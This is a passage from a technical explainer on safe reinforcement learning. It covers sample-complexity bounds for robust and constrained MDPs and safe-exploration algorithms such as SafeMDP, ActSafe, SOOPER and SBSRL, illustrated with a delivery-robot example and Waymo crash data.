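According to Waymo, a difference becomes statistically significant sooner when there are more observations or the difference is larger. Crashes of all kinds, counted together, are common enough to compare after fewer miles than the rarer kinds alone. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study that found 1.28 Waymo crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

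These calculations cover only evidence from driving. In a post quoted by Jones in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), Lorenzo Strigini points out that the statistical argument also assumes that the system and how people use it stay the same. A software update or a new city may break that assumption. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

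RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warns that it may be impossible to measure driverless cars' safety accurately until a great many are on the road. Developers therefore need other evidence to justify the first deployment. Waymo approves a system for release using a safety case, a structured argument with test results, and uses crash statistics as a check afterwards.

### From one probability to a whole MDP

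The robot has one unknown number, but an MDP has a row of unknown probabilities for every state-action pair. Consider an MDP with 100 states, 4 actions, 10 possible next states for each pair, γ = 0.9 and known rewards between 0 and 1. The agent wants every row to be accurate to within an L1 distance e, with 95% confidence for all 400 rows together. The L1 inequality that Petrik and Russell use, with 10 possible next states instead of all 100, gives the number of samples per pair:

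n = (2/e²) · ln(400 · 2¹⁰ / 0.05).

The logarithm is about 15.9. For e = 0.1, n is therefore about 3,200, or 1.3 million samples for the whole MDP.

An error of 0.1 seems small, but its effect on the value of a policy can be large:

1. The discounted return is between 0 and 1/(1 − γ) = 10, so the values of two states can differ by up to 10.
2. An L1 error of 0.1 moves at most 0.05 of the probability from one next state to another, which changes the average next value by at most 0.5.
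3. Discounting reduces this to 0.45 for one step.
4. The same error can occur at every later step, so the total is at most 0.45 · (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5.

A robust planner using this set might therefore guarantee a return 4.5 lower than the one it estimates, on a scale from 0 to 10. To reduce the possible error to 0.5, the agent has to make e nine times smaller, which takes 81 times as many samples, or about 258,000 per pair and 103 million in total. At one step per second, this would take more than three years, even if the agent could try any pair at any time.

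*Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Simão, 2023) describes a way for an agent to track these requirements while it explores. The agent counts a state-action pair as known after m visits, where m depends on the required accuracy and confidence. If the planner queries any other pair, it receives "I do not know". R-max, the standard exploration algorithm that risked getting stuck in Moldovan and Abbeel's grid of cliffs, assigns a high reward to unknown pairs so that the agent will visit them.

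Safety limits on whole runs can be just as demanding. Moldovan and Abbeel's planner calculates a lower bound on the probability of getting home by using the average model under the agent's belief and subtracting a penalty at each step. The penalty is half the expected L1 distance between the true transition probabilities and the average ones. Suppose a step has two equally likely outcomes and the agent has observed it 100 times. The penalty is about 0.04, so ten such steps lower the bound by 0.4. To keep the total penalty at 0.05, the agent would need about 6,400 observations of each step. The penalty applies even if both outcomes are equally safe, so the bound is easy to calculate but sometimes very pessimistic.

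### Why fewer samples can be enough

The 258,000 figure comes from requiring every row to be accurate in every respect. To estimate only the best achievable value, the agent can estimate just the average value of the next state, as Petrik and Russell's RSVF does. This is a single average of numbers between 0 and 10, so Hoeffding's inequality applies and the 2¹⁰ term disappears. Limiting the error in the final value to 0.5 then takes about 157,000 samples per pair.

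Bounding the variance more tightly gives a larger saving, removing one factor of 1/(1 − γ) from the number of samples. The calculation so far allows the value of the next state to vary as much as possible at every step. But the return of the whole run is also between 0 and 10, which limits the variance of all steps combined. If one step contributes most of that variance, the others can contribute only a little.

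Azar, Munos and Kappen (2013), in *Minimax PAC Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, used this argument to prove that the total number of samples needed for a value error of ε is of the order

SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²),

apart from logarithmic factors. They also proved that no method can do better than this order on every MDP. In the example, the formula gives 1.6 million samples in total, or 4,000 per pair. The same formula with (1 − γ)⁴ gives 16 million. The real requirements are higher because the formula leaves out constants and logarithms, so these figures are useful mainly for comparison.

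In these formulas, the required number of samples depends heavily on the planning horizon. Increasing γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the horizon ten times longer and, for the same ε, requires a thousand times as many samples. Part of that increase arises because the maximum possible return also grows, from 10 to 100. If the permitted error grows in proportion to the return, the number of samples rises only tenfold.

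A "generative model" is a simulator that can produce a sample from any state-action pair on request. An agent in the real environment has to travel to each state first, and some states may be rare or dangerous to reach.

### The price of robustness and of strict limits

Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, extended this analysis to robust MDPs. They found that the amount of data needed depends on how the designer measures the size σ of the uncertainty set. If σ is a total variation distance (half the L1 distance), a robust MDP needs no more data than an ordinary one, and a large set needs less. With a large set, the imaginary adversary can move the agent towards the worst state from anywhere. This brings the worst-case values of different states closer together, so estimation errors matter less.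 The guaranteed return is also lower, so needing less data is no reason to choose a large set. If σ is a chi-squared distance, which gives extra weight to changes in rare transitions, a robust MDP can need substantially more data than an ordinary one.

These results treat σ as fixed. The designer chooses it to cover differences between the simulator and the real environment, and more samples from the simulator reduce only the error in estimating the centre of the set. Suppose the delivery robot practises in a yard where p is 0.01, and street conditions could raise p by as much as 0.03. After a million trips in the yard, the robot would have a very precise estimate of p there, but its upper bound for the street would still be 0.04, so it would keep taking the long route.

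For constrained MDPs, the amount of data depends on whether the final policy may exceed the budget slightly. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, proved that a constrained MDP needs about as much data as an ordinary one if the policy may exceed the limit by ε. If it must not exceed the limit at all, the order rises to

SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ ε² ζ²).

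Here ζ is the largest margin by which any policy can satisfy the constraint. They also proved a lower bound of the same order, so the extra data requirement comes from the problem rather than their algorithm.

The formula follows from how much return the agent loses by keeping a safety margin. To be sure of staying within the true limit, the agent plans with a limit that is stricter by Δ. It can meet the stricter limit by mixing its preferred policy with the safest one, giving the safest policy a weight of Δ/ζ. This lowers the return by at most Δ/((1 − γ)ζ). For the loss to be at most ε, Δ can be no larger than ε(1 − γ)ζ. The agent therefore has to estimate costs to within Δ rather than ε, and substituting Δ for ε in the ordinary formula gives the stricter one.

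The table compares the orders for the MDP with 100 states and 4 actions, again with ε = 0.5 and without constants or logarithms.

| Problem | Order of the total number of samples | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MDP | SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) | 1.6 million |
| Robust, total variation, σ = 0.2 | SA / ((1 − γ)² max(1 − γ, σ) ε²) | 0.8 million |
| Robust, chi-squared, σ = 0.2 | SA(1 + σ) / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | 19 million |
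| Constrained, small violation allowed | SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) | 1.6 million |
| Constrained, no violation, ζ = 1 | SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) | 160 million |

If ζ, the margin by which the safest policy meets the limit, is 1, the strict constraint takes 100 times as much data. If the margin is only 0.1, it takes 10,000 times as much.

The delivery robot that tossed a coin before each trip shows the same effect. With p = 0.04 and a budget of 0.02 falls per trip, it earned 7.8 on average. If it knows only that p is at most 0.05, it can take the short route on 40% of trips instead of half, and the average drops to 7.44. Lowering the upper bound to 0.05 would typically take about 1,300 short trips, with around 50 falls. The proofs avoid this problem because all their samples come from a simulator, where accidents do no damage.

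### What makes low uncertainty reachable

All these counts assume that the agent can repeat a trial under the same conditions. If the first fall destroys the robot, the tests that allow one or two falls are useless, and at p = 0.01 the robot has a 56% chance of being destroyed during the 81-trip test. A fleet of ten identical robots that share their data needs only about eight trips from each, so each has roughly an 8% chance of falling. The expected total number of falls is the same, but the designer is unlikely to lose more than a few robots.

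The dynamics also have to be stable for long enough. Suppose wear can raise p by up to v on every trip. After n trips without a fall, the upper bound on the present p is then about

3/n + vn/2.

The first term shrinks with more data, while the second grows because older trips are weaker evidence about the present. Their sum can't fall below √(6v). If the rate of wear, v, is above about 0.00022 per trip, or 0.022 per hundred trips, this minimum is higher than the break-even point, and no number of fall-free trips can justify the short route. At lower rates of wear, fall-free trips can justify it, but the robot has to keep taking the short route or its evidence will go out of date.

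Estimating fewer unknown parameters takes fewer samples. If the short route has ten corners and the robot treats the whole route as one risk, it needs 81 trips without a fall. If it uses a rectangular set, with a separate bound for each corner, it needs 1,431 trips to reach the same conclusion. Each trip carries the same dangers in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the robot represents its uncertainty.

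Larger problems can have similar structure. In a factored MDP, several variables describe the state, and each variable depends on only a few of the others. According to Simão, algorithms that use this structure can find better policies with orders of magnitude less data. For example, a problem might have four actions and ten variables with two values each, where the next value of each variable depends on two variables. A planner that ignores the structure has to treat this as 1,024 separate states and needs about 590 million samples for an L1 error of 0.1 in every row, by the same formula as before. A planner that uses the structure has to learn only 160 small distributions. Each must be ten times as accurate because the errors of the ten variables can add up, but every step provides a sample for all ten variables. If visits are spread evenly, about 3 million samples are enough.

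Shared parameters also let an agent learn about places before it visits them, which Moldovan and Abbeel call critical for safety. If every corridor has the same floor covering, a slip in a wide corridor is evidence that the agent could also slip in a narrow one beside a staircase. An agent that treats the corridors as unrelated can learn this only by entering the narrow one.

Smoothness has a similar effect when states and actions are continuous. Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, assume that the dynamics have no noise and that similar states and actions lead to similar results. If action a′ in state s′ led to s″, then the result of action a in state s must be within a distance of

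L_s · d(s, s′) + L_a · d(a, a′)

from s″. The constants L_s and L_a limit how fast the result can change with the state and the action. Each observation gives one such region, and the true result must be in the overlap of all of them, so more data can only reduce the uncertainty.

Suppose a test shows that the robot slides 10 cm outwards when it takes a corner at 1 m/s, and the kerb is 20 cm away. If the slide changes by at most 50 cm for each extra metre per second, any speed below 1.2 m/s is safe. If a second test at almost 1.2 m/s then shows a slide of 12 cm, the robot can go up to nearly 1.36 m/s. A looser bound of 100 cm would also be valid, but the first test would then cover only speeds below 1.1 m/s. A bound that is too small would make the guarantee false.

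Smoothness helps less when many quantities matter. Testing every combination of ten values per quantity takes 100 tests for two quantities and a million for six. Noise increases the number further, because the agent has to repeat each test to separate the effect of the noise from that of the dynamics.

A faithful simulator makes large samples practical, but they help only if the designer can bound the simulator's error. If p is 0.01 in the simulator and the true value could be higher by up to b, the upper bound is 0.01 + b. The robot can take the short route only if b is below about 0.026. Simulated trips do not reduce b, so the designer needs evidence from physics or real trips to establish it.

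Recorded data can replace new trials if they cover the relevant actions. If human operators took the short route on 1% of trips, the robot needs records of about 8,100 trips to find 81 short ones. If they never took it, more records of their trips won't help. More generally, Simão notes that an agent with a fixed dataset can reduce its parameter uncertainty only to a limited degree. The data must also cover the relevant conditions. If the operators took the short route only on dry days, 81 trips without a fall would provide little evidence about the risk of falling in rain.

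Finally, some hazards can be detected before they do damage. Suppose every fall begins with a slip that the robot can detect, and tests on a padded floor have shown that at most one slip in five ends in a fall. We can then show that p is below 0.036 by showing that slips happen on fewer than 18% of trips, which takes 15 trips without a slip. If the true slip rate is 5% and one slip in five ends in a fall, p is still 0.01, but the chance of a fall during the test drops from 56% to 14%. A robot that can stop safely at the first sign of a slip reduces that chance further.

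This calculation depends on how the warnings relate to the harm. In Waymo's data, crashes with any injury were 82% below the human benchmark, and those with a serious injury or death were 95% below it. An estimate based on the more common crashes would have understated the improvement in the serious ones. The relationship also varies by type of crash. Injury crashes at intersections were down by 96%, but front-to-rear ones were down by only 48%. If a developer's most frequent warnings come from one type of accident and most of the severe harm comes from another, a developer who relies on the common events may overestimate or underestimate the risk of the rare ones.

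## Learning the environment while staying in the known safe region

An agent that has to be safe while it learns can collect data only where it already knows enough. For the delivery robot this looks like a dead end, because the long route never reveals anything about the short one. Safe exploration therefore needs some structure that connects what the agent has measured to what it has not yet tried. Given that structure, most methods repeat the same loop:

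1. The agent starts with a set of states, actions or policies that it knows to be safe.
2. It calculates error margins for the options outside the set and accepts an option only if it is safe even at the pessimistic end of its margin.
3. Among the safe options, it chooses one that would teach it a lot, often near the edge of the set.
4. It tries that option and updates its estimates, which narrows the error margins.
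5. It adds all the options that now pass the pessimistic test and goes back to step 3.

The loop ends when no safe measurement would teach the agent anything useful.

### How one measurement certifies a neighbour

In the cornering example from the previous section, the robot slid 10 cm at 1 m/s, and the slide changed by at most 50 cm for each extra metre per second. Suppose the robot can choose speeds in steps of 0.1 m/s and may slide at most 20 cm. The first test then certifies speeds up to 1.2 m/s, and tests at those speeds may certify faster ones. The table shows which speeds the robot can certify if its measurements are exact, and which if it has to allow for an error of 2 cm.

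| Speed tested (m/s) | True slide (cm) | Fastest certified speed, exact | Fastest certified speed, 2 cm error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1.3 | 13.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.4 | 15.5 | 1.4 | not tested |
| 1.5 | 18 | not tested | not tested |
| 1.6 | 21 | not tested | not tested |

With exact measurements, the robot stops increasing its speed at 1.4 m/s. Another step could add 5 cm, and only 4.5 cm of margin remains, so the robot never learns that 1.5 m/s is also safe. With the error allowance, it stops increasing its speed at 1.3 m/s.

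The general rule comes from Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*. Each state has a safety value that must be at least h. A state s counts as safe if some state s′ in the current safe set satisfies

l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h,

where l(s′) is the lower end of the error margin at s′, d is the distance between the two states, and L limits how fast the safety value can change with distance.

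### Keeping a way home

An agent can get stuck even if it visits only safe states, so Moldovan and Abbeel define safety by the probability that the agent can return home. In their definition, an operator recalls the agent at a random time, after 1,000 steps on average if γ = 0.999. An exploration policy is safe at level 0.9 if some return policy would then bring the agent home with a probability of at least 0.9. This probability accounts for both randomness in the environment and the agent's uncertainty about the model.

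The agent has to choose its return policy without knowing which model is true. For example, a robot may know that exactly one of the two corridors out of a basement has a hole in the floor, but not which one. There is a safe way out in either case, but going down to the basement is still risky. Planning with the average model does not solve the problem, because a policy can be safe under the average of two models and unsafe under the actual belief.

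Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether any policy is safe in this sense is NP-hard. Their proof turns a logical formula into an MDP in which the value of each true-or-false variable opens or blocks certain paths, and the agent considers all combinations of values equally likely. A way home exists under at least one combination only if the formula can be true, and deciding whether a formula can be true is a known NP-hard problem.

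The practical algorithm uses the lower bound from the previous section. It first finds the return policy with the highest lower bound on the probability of getting home, then solves a constrained MDP for the most informative exploration policy that meets the safety level. If the agent's belief is right, every policy the algorithm accepts is safe. It also rejects some safe policies, so its exploration is not guaranteed to be near-optimal. In one small grid, it overestimated the probability of failure by a factor of two.

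The algorithm was tested on a map of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 20 m squares. A simulated rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of at most 5 degrees. The table shows how much the uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, fell in 15,000 steps.

| Required chance of getting home | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
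| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| no requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The rover without a safety requirement soon got stuck in a crater and learned the least, so safety and exploration can support each other in terrain with traps. Among the safe rovers, however, the one with a safety level of 0.70 learned almost five times as much as the one with 0.98, but it was allowed a 30% chance of not getting home. A rover that applied the 0.98 level to the average model did as badly as the one with no requirement.

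### SafeMDP on rover terrain

Turchetta and colleagues make the calculation much easier by treating where actions lead separately from what is safe. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes that the results of actions are deterministic and known to the agent, so only the safety values are unknown. The agent models these values with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a standard deviation for every state. The standard deviation is small close to earlier measurements.

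SafeMDP visits a new state only if the smoothness rule certifies it, the agent can reach it in one step from the current safe set, and a path of certified states leads back. The algorithm then looks for "expanders", safe states where a favourable measurement would certify at least one new state. It takes the shortest safe path to the most uncertain expander and makes a measurement there.

The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state. It also guarantees that after a finite number of measurements the agent has found every state it could safely reach with measurements accurate to ε. The task has no reward, so finding all these states replaces near-optimal return as the measure of performance. The proof requires a safe starting set and a known bound on the complexity of the safety function, in addition to the smoothness limit L.

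In the experiment, a simulated rover explored 120 by 70 metres of Martian terrain, divided into 1 m squares. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but Turchetta and colleagues set the limit at 25 degrees for safety. In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach and attempted no unsafe moves. A version without expanders was also safe but covered only a small part of the area. A version that did not check that it could return soon got stuck, and two explorers without the safety limit attempted unsafe moves.

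These runs used much narrower error margins than the theorem requires. The margin is √β standard deviations on either side of the estimate, and the theorem sets

β = 2B + 300 · γ_t · log³(t/δ),

where B is the complexity bound and γ_t here measures how much t observations can reveal. After 100 measurements with δ = 0.05, the second term is about 132,000γ_t. The experiment used β = 2. If γ_t were 1, the theorem's margins would be over 250 times as wide, and the rover would hardly have left its starting area. The experiment therefore shows that the loop works on realistic terrain, but it does not test the guarantee.

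### Exploring within a budget for average cost

A limit on expected cost gives the agent another way out of the known region, because it can try something risky on a small share of runs. Wendl and colleagues describe DOPE (Bura and colleagues, 2022) as a model-based method that uses optimism and pessimism to guarantee safety and optimality in small problems with a finite number of states. Optimism about reward leads the agent to try options that might be good, while pessimism about expected cost limits how often it tries them to what the budget permits in the worst plausible case.

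The delivery robot can apply the same principle. Suppose that a fall counts only as a cost, that the budget is 0.02 expected falls per trip, and that the robot knows p to be at most 0.2. If it takes the short route with a probability of 10%, it stays within budget even at p = 0.2. Each short trip without a fall is evidence that p is lower, so the robot can gradually take the route more often. After 149 such trips it has shown with 95% confidence that p is at most 0.02, and it can take the short route every time. (This calculation leaves out the wider margin that repeated checks require.)

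Reaching 149 short trips takes about 485 trips in total, including 336 on the long route. At p = 0.01 the short route returns 9.9 on average and the long one returns 6, so the robot's total return is about 1,300 lower than if it had always taken the short route. These figures assume the robot doesn't fall during the short trips. Only 22% of robots would make 149 short trips without a fall, and the rest would need longer.

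### ActSafe and unknown dynamics

For a machine with continuous states and actions, the agent usually has to learn the dynamics too. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) maintains a safe set of policies instead of states. The algorithm is given the reward and cost functions and models the unknown dynamics with a Gaussian process. It accepts a policy if its expected cost is within budget under every plausible model, or if it is close enough to an accepted policy that the remaining margin covers the possible difference in cost.

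ActSafe learns in two stages. In the first, it ignores the task and runs whichever safe policy is likely to pass through the most uncertain states. This stage is necessary because the best policy may lie outside the initial safe set, and an agent that only pursued reward might never collect the data needed to certify that policy as safe. In the second stage, ActSafe maximises the return within the enlarged safe set.

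The proof assumes Gaussian noise, smooth dynamics and costs, a known bound on the complexity of the dynamics, and at least one policy that is safe from the start. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost then stays within the limit in every episode, and the final policy is within ε of the best policy reachable in a given number of expansions. The bound on the number of episodes is very large because it contains the sixth power of the episode length.

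In tests on a pendulum and a cart with a pole, the Gaussian process version incurred no safety cost in its ten learning episodes. Two comparison methods that did not plan for the worst plausible model exceeded the cost limit but reached higher returns, so pessimism measurably reduced returns.

A second version of ActSafe uses neural networks and controls robots from camera images. It checks the constraint against an ensemble, a small group of networks trained on the same data, and treats disagreement among them as uncertainty. The theorem does not cover this version. The experiments also began with 200,000 steps of data collection in which safety did not count, the equivalent of 200 Safety Gym episodes. After this warm-up, ActSafe broke the limit much less than the other methods. Its return was slightly below that of LAMBDA, an earlier method that broke the limit much more. In three tasks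 that gave a reward only at the goal, ActSafe broke the limit once and clearly outperformed a version that maximized only reward. The warm-up was less than 5% of the data, according to As and colleagues. On a real machine, though, damage would be most likely during this period.

### Learning without resets

ActSafe returns to a starting state after every episode. A drone in flight can't do this, so it has to learn from one continuous run. *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to this case. The method needs a region where a known controller can keep the system indefinitely, such as a stable hover. Every plan must respect all limits and end in that region under every plausible model. Under at least one plausible model, the plan must also pass through a state where the dynamics are still uncertain.

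The agent may never arrive at that state, since it doesn't know the dynamics. But it learns something in either case. If its model is accurate to within e at every step and the noise is at most w, the planned and actual paths differ after h steps by at most

(e + w) · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(h−1)),

where L limits how fast differences between two paths can grow. If the actual difference is larger, the agent must have passed through a point where its model was less accurate than e, and the measurement there is informative. If the difference is smaller, the agent has come close to the uncertain state that it was aiming for.

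With L = 1.1, the factor in this formula is 57 after 20 steps and 443 after 40. Long plans therefore need a very accurate model unless errors tend to shrink as the system runs. For L above 1, the bound on learning time grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the system respects its limits at every moment, which is stricter than ActSafe's limit on an average. The proof requires noise with a known maximum, so it does not cover Gaussian noise. Prajapat and colleagues also developed SageDynX, a version that learns the dynamics only where they matter for the task. It compares the best return still plausible with the return it can already guarantee, and stops exploring when the two are close.

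In simulation tests, SageDynX controlled a drone and a racing car, each of which had to follow a path. The score was the total deviation from the path taken by a controller given the true dynamics. SageDynX deviated about a tenth as much as either a controller that did not learn or a method that explored first and pursued the task later. Calculating the car's controls took about 32 milliseconds, fast enough for real-time use.

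### SOOPER and its policy prior

An agent that explores first and performs later may do very badly in the meantime. Wendl and colleagues measure this with cumulative regret, the total return lost over all episodes compared with the best safe policy. Their method, SOOPER, starts from a cautious policy, trained for example in a simulator, and uses it as a fallback:

1. Before each action, the agent adds up the cost so far in the episode.
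2. It adds a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if it takes the action and then hands over to the fallback.
3. If the sum is below the budget, it takes the action. Otherwise the fallback takes over.

If the budget is 2 and the cost so far is 1.2, the agent continues when the estimate is 0.7, but the fallback takes control when the estimate is 0.9.

Between episodes, SOOPER trains its exploring policy inside the learned model. Whenever the fallback would step in, the simulated run ends, and the policy receives a pessimistic estimate of the return the fallback would have earned from there. The policy therefore learns to avoid triggering the fallback when it can safely earn more without it. A bonus for visiting uncertain states keeps the policy exploring. Because the simulated problem has no cost constraint, standard learning algorithms can solve it.

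Under the assumptions listed in the first section, the expected cost stays within budget in every episode with high probability. Cumulative regret over N episodes grows roughly in proportion to √N, multiplied by a factor that depends on the complexity of the dynamics. If that factor grows slowly, quadrupling the number of episodes roughly halves the average regret per episode.

The version used in the experiments estimates uncertainty with an ensemble of neural networks, so the proof does not directly apply to it. In five simulated tasks where the true dynamics differed from those used to train the fallback, SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout learning. Its return matched or exceeded that of every other method that stayed within the limit. Wendl and colleagues also trained it on a real remote-controlled car that had to get past three tyres. Across five training runs, the return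 was roughly double the fallback's, and the average cost stayed within the limit. This is some of the best evidence that the approach works on hardware, although five runs of one task give little information about rare failures.

### Checking a finite sample of models

Most of these guarantees require the worst case over infinitely many plausible models, which nobody can calculate exactly. ActSafe approximates it, and SOOPER replaces it with a penalty for uncertainty. SBSRL, by Vignola and colleagues, instead draws a finite number of random models and accepts a policy only if it meets a slightly stricter cost limit under all of them. The method is safe if at least one sampled model is close enough to the true model.

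The number of samples that this requires is

M ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − exp(−D(B²/2 + φ))),

where D is the number of state variables, B is the complexity bound and φ is larger when the match has to be closer. With D = 4, B = 2, φ = 1 and δ = 0.05, M is about 490,000. With B = 3 it is about 11 billion. A realistic φ would be much larger still. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps with a maximum cost of 1 per step, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the initial policy is a full unit below the budget. The closest model must then match the true dynamics to within 0.000005 everywhere. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and report that far fewer samples were enough in practice.

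SBSRL also explores differently, by maximising the return while requiring each policy to pass through a minimum amount of uncertainty. If the policy with the best return is already informative enough, the requirement changes nothing. Once no safe policy can meet the requirement, the agent has learned what it can and stops exploring. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the expected cost stays within budget in every episode, and the final return is within ε of the best that the agent could reach through safe changes.

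With Gaussian processes, SBSRL reached near-optimal returns on the pendulum and cart-pole tasks and kept to the cost limit in every episode. A version that checked only the average model broke the limit in both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL also learned faster than ActSafe with three or five episodes of pure exploration. For a real racing car, Vignola and colleagues used an ensemble of neural networks and started from recorded driving data. Over three runs, the car improved on its initial policy and stayed within the limit, while a version that used the average estimate had higher costs.

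### How remaining uncertainty limits the return

With Gaussian processes, ten times as many measurements take about a thousand times as long to process. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) replaced Gaussian processes with a weighted average of nearby measurements. The time for each update does not grow with the amount of data. Their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, otherwise works much like SafeMDP and assumes known deterministic transitions and a safe starting set. It needs a known smoothness limit L but no separate complexity bound.

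After exploring, CoLSafe-MDP maximises reward inside the certified region. With probability at least 1 − δ, it never enters an unsafe state, and its return is within

ε = 2β̄ / (1 − γ)

of the best policy restricted to safe, reachable states. Here β̄ is the error margin that remains when exploration ends. The formula follows from adding up errors. The algorithm plans with optimistic rewards, which can be too high by up to 2β̄ at each step, and the discounted sum of these errors is at most 2β̄(1 + γ + γ² + …). With β̄ = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, ε is 0.4. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 20, so the agent gives up at most 2% of it.

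More data can't make β̄ arbitrarily small. Each average includes measurements from up to a distance λ away, where the true value can differ by Lλ, so β̄ is always above Lλ. The experiments used L = 0.08, λ = 1 and γ = 0.99. The guaranteed gap was therefore more than 16, while rewards between 0 and 1 would total at most 100.

A smaller λ reduces this error but leaves fewer measurements for each average. With λ = 0.1 on the experiments' grid of 400 squares, the algorithm could average only measurements from the same square. At the noise level in the experiments and δ = 0.05, an error margin of 0.01 would then require about 11,500 measurements per square, or 4.6 million in total.

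Murali and colleagues compared CoLSafe-MDP with SNO-MDP, a 2020 method based on Gaussian processes. On the 400-square grid, both reached similar rewards without violations, and CoLSafe-MDP needed more iterations but much less computing time. On a Martian map of 40 by 40 squares, CoLSafe-MDP's exploration phase took 0.79 seconds versus 10.73 for SNO-MDP, and its learned policy had an average reward of 0.981 versus 0.567. SNO-MDP also entered an unsafe state once. Murali and colleagues attribute the higher reward to a larger safe region, with 1,979 certified states versus 674. However, the map has only 1,600 squares, so 1,979 cannot be a count of distinct squares, and the size of this advantage is uncertain.

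### The best policy the agent can reach

"Near-optimal" has a different meaning in each of these theorems.

| Method | What the theorem keeps within its limit | What it compares the result with |
|---|---|---|
| Moldovan and Abbeel | chance of not getting home | nothing |
| SafeMDP | every state visited | all states the agent can safely reach and certify |
| ActSafe | expected cost of each episode | best policy within a given number of expansions |
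| SageDynX | every state and action | best connected policy over a limited horizon |
| SOOPER | expected cost of each episode | best policy that meets the true limit |
| SBSRL | expected cost of each episode | best connected policy with a safety margin |
| CoLSafe-MDP | every state visited | best policy in the safe, reachable region |

A policy is "connected" if the agent can reach it from its initial policies by gradual changes that are all safe. Suppose a tall load makes the delivery robot sway dangerously between 1.5 and 2 m/s but not between 2 and 2.5 m/s. The robot earns 7 per trip at 1.4 m/s and would earn 10 at 2.2 m/s. If it starts at 1 m/s, it can work its way up to 1.4 m/s and no further. This result is near-optimal by the theorem's definition, even though the best safe policy earns 3 more per trip.

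More precise measurements would not help here, because the speeds in between really are unsafe. The designer would have to supply a safe starting point on the other side, for example from a simulator test. By contrast, the robot in the first table stopped at 1.4 m/s because of the safety margin, although 1.5 m/s was safe. Finer speed steps would have removed that obstacle. Vignola and colleagues similarly note that a smaller margin can join safe regions that would otherwise be separate.

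SOOPER's comparison with the true optimum requires a stronger assumption about its starting policy, which serves as the fallback. From every state, the fallback's expected future cost must be no higher than the best safe policy's. The fallback could then take over wherever the best safe policy goes without exceeding the budget, so the safety check interferes less with that policy as the uncertainty shrinks. The proof also requires the best safe policy to stay strictly below the budget. Finding a fallback that meets the cost condition can itself be a hard problem.

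A limit on average cost can also make the gap easier to cross. If the limit is 0.02 falls per trip and driving at 2.2 m/s causes at most one fall per trip, the robot can try that speed on 2% of trips without trying the speeds in between. It could not do this if every trip had to be safe. ActSafe and SBSRL do not use this option because they search among policies that always take the same action in the same state.

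### What a small starting margin costs

The risk of the agent's starting policy also determines how fast it can learn. In the budget example, the long route caused no falls, so the robot could use the whole budget to try the short route. If the long route also causes falls at a known rate, less of the budget remains for the short route. The table repeats the calculation for different fall rates on the long route, again with a budget of 0.02, an initial upper bound of 0.2 on p, and no falls on the short route.

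| Fall rate on the long route | Starting margin | Short trips allowed at first | Total trips until the short route is always allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 10% | 485 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 5.3% | 820 |
| 0.015 | 0.005 | 2.7% | 1,490 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0% | never |

Researchers have studied this effect in bandit problems, which are single-state problems in which the agent repeatedly picks an action and observes a noisy result. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) studies a case where the loss and the safety value both depend linearly on the same unknown parameters. The agent may choose only actions with a safety value of at most c. The action zero is known to have a safety value of 0, so the agent starts with a margin of c.

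At first, the agent tries random actions close to zero, which are safe whatever the unknown numbers are. The permitted distance from zero is proportional to c. Halving c halves the size of the actions and their effects but leaves the noise the same, so the agent needs about four times as many trials for the same accuracy. A smaller margin only made the delivery robot's tests less frequent, but here it also makes each test less informative.

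The performance lost to caution also depends on how far the best safe action lies below the safety limit. Amani and colleagues proved that if this margin is positive and known, the regret over T rounds grows in proportion to √T, apart from logarithmic factors, which is the same rate as without a safety constraint. If the best action lies exactly on the limit, their bound grows as T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000.

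An agent with imperfect knowledge has to stay a little below the safety limit. If the best action is below the limit by some margin, the agent can confirm that it is safe after a limited amount of exploration and loses nothing more from caution. If the best action is on the limit, the agent can only approach it. After n rounds of exploration, its error is about 1/√n, and it loses about that much in each remaining round. Over T rounds, the total loss is roughly n + T/√n, which is smallest when n is about T^(2/3).

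Amani and colleagues do not show that every algorithm must lose this much when the best action is on the limit. But the best action is on the limit in many practical problems, because a constraint that lowers performance usually does so by ruling out a better action just beyond it.

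## Relying on a trusted policy or a mentor

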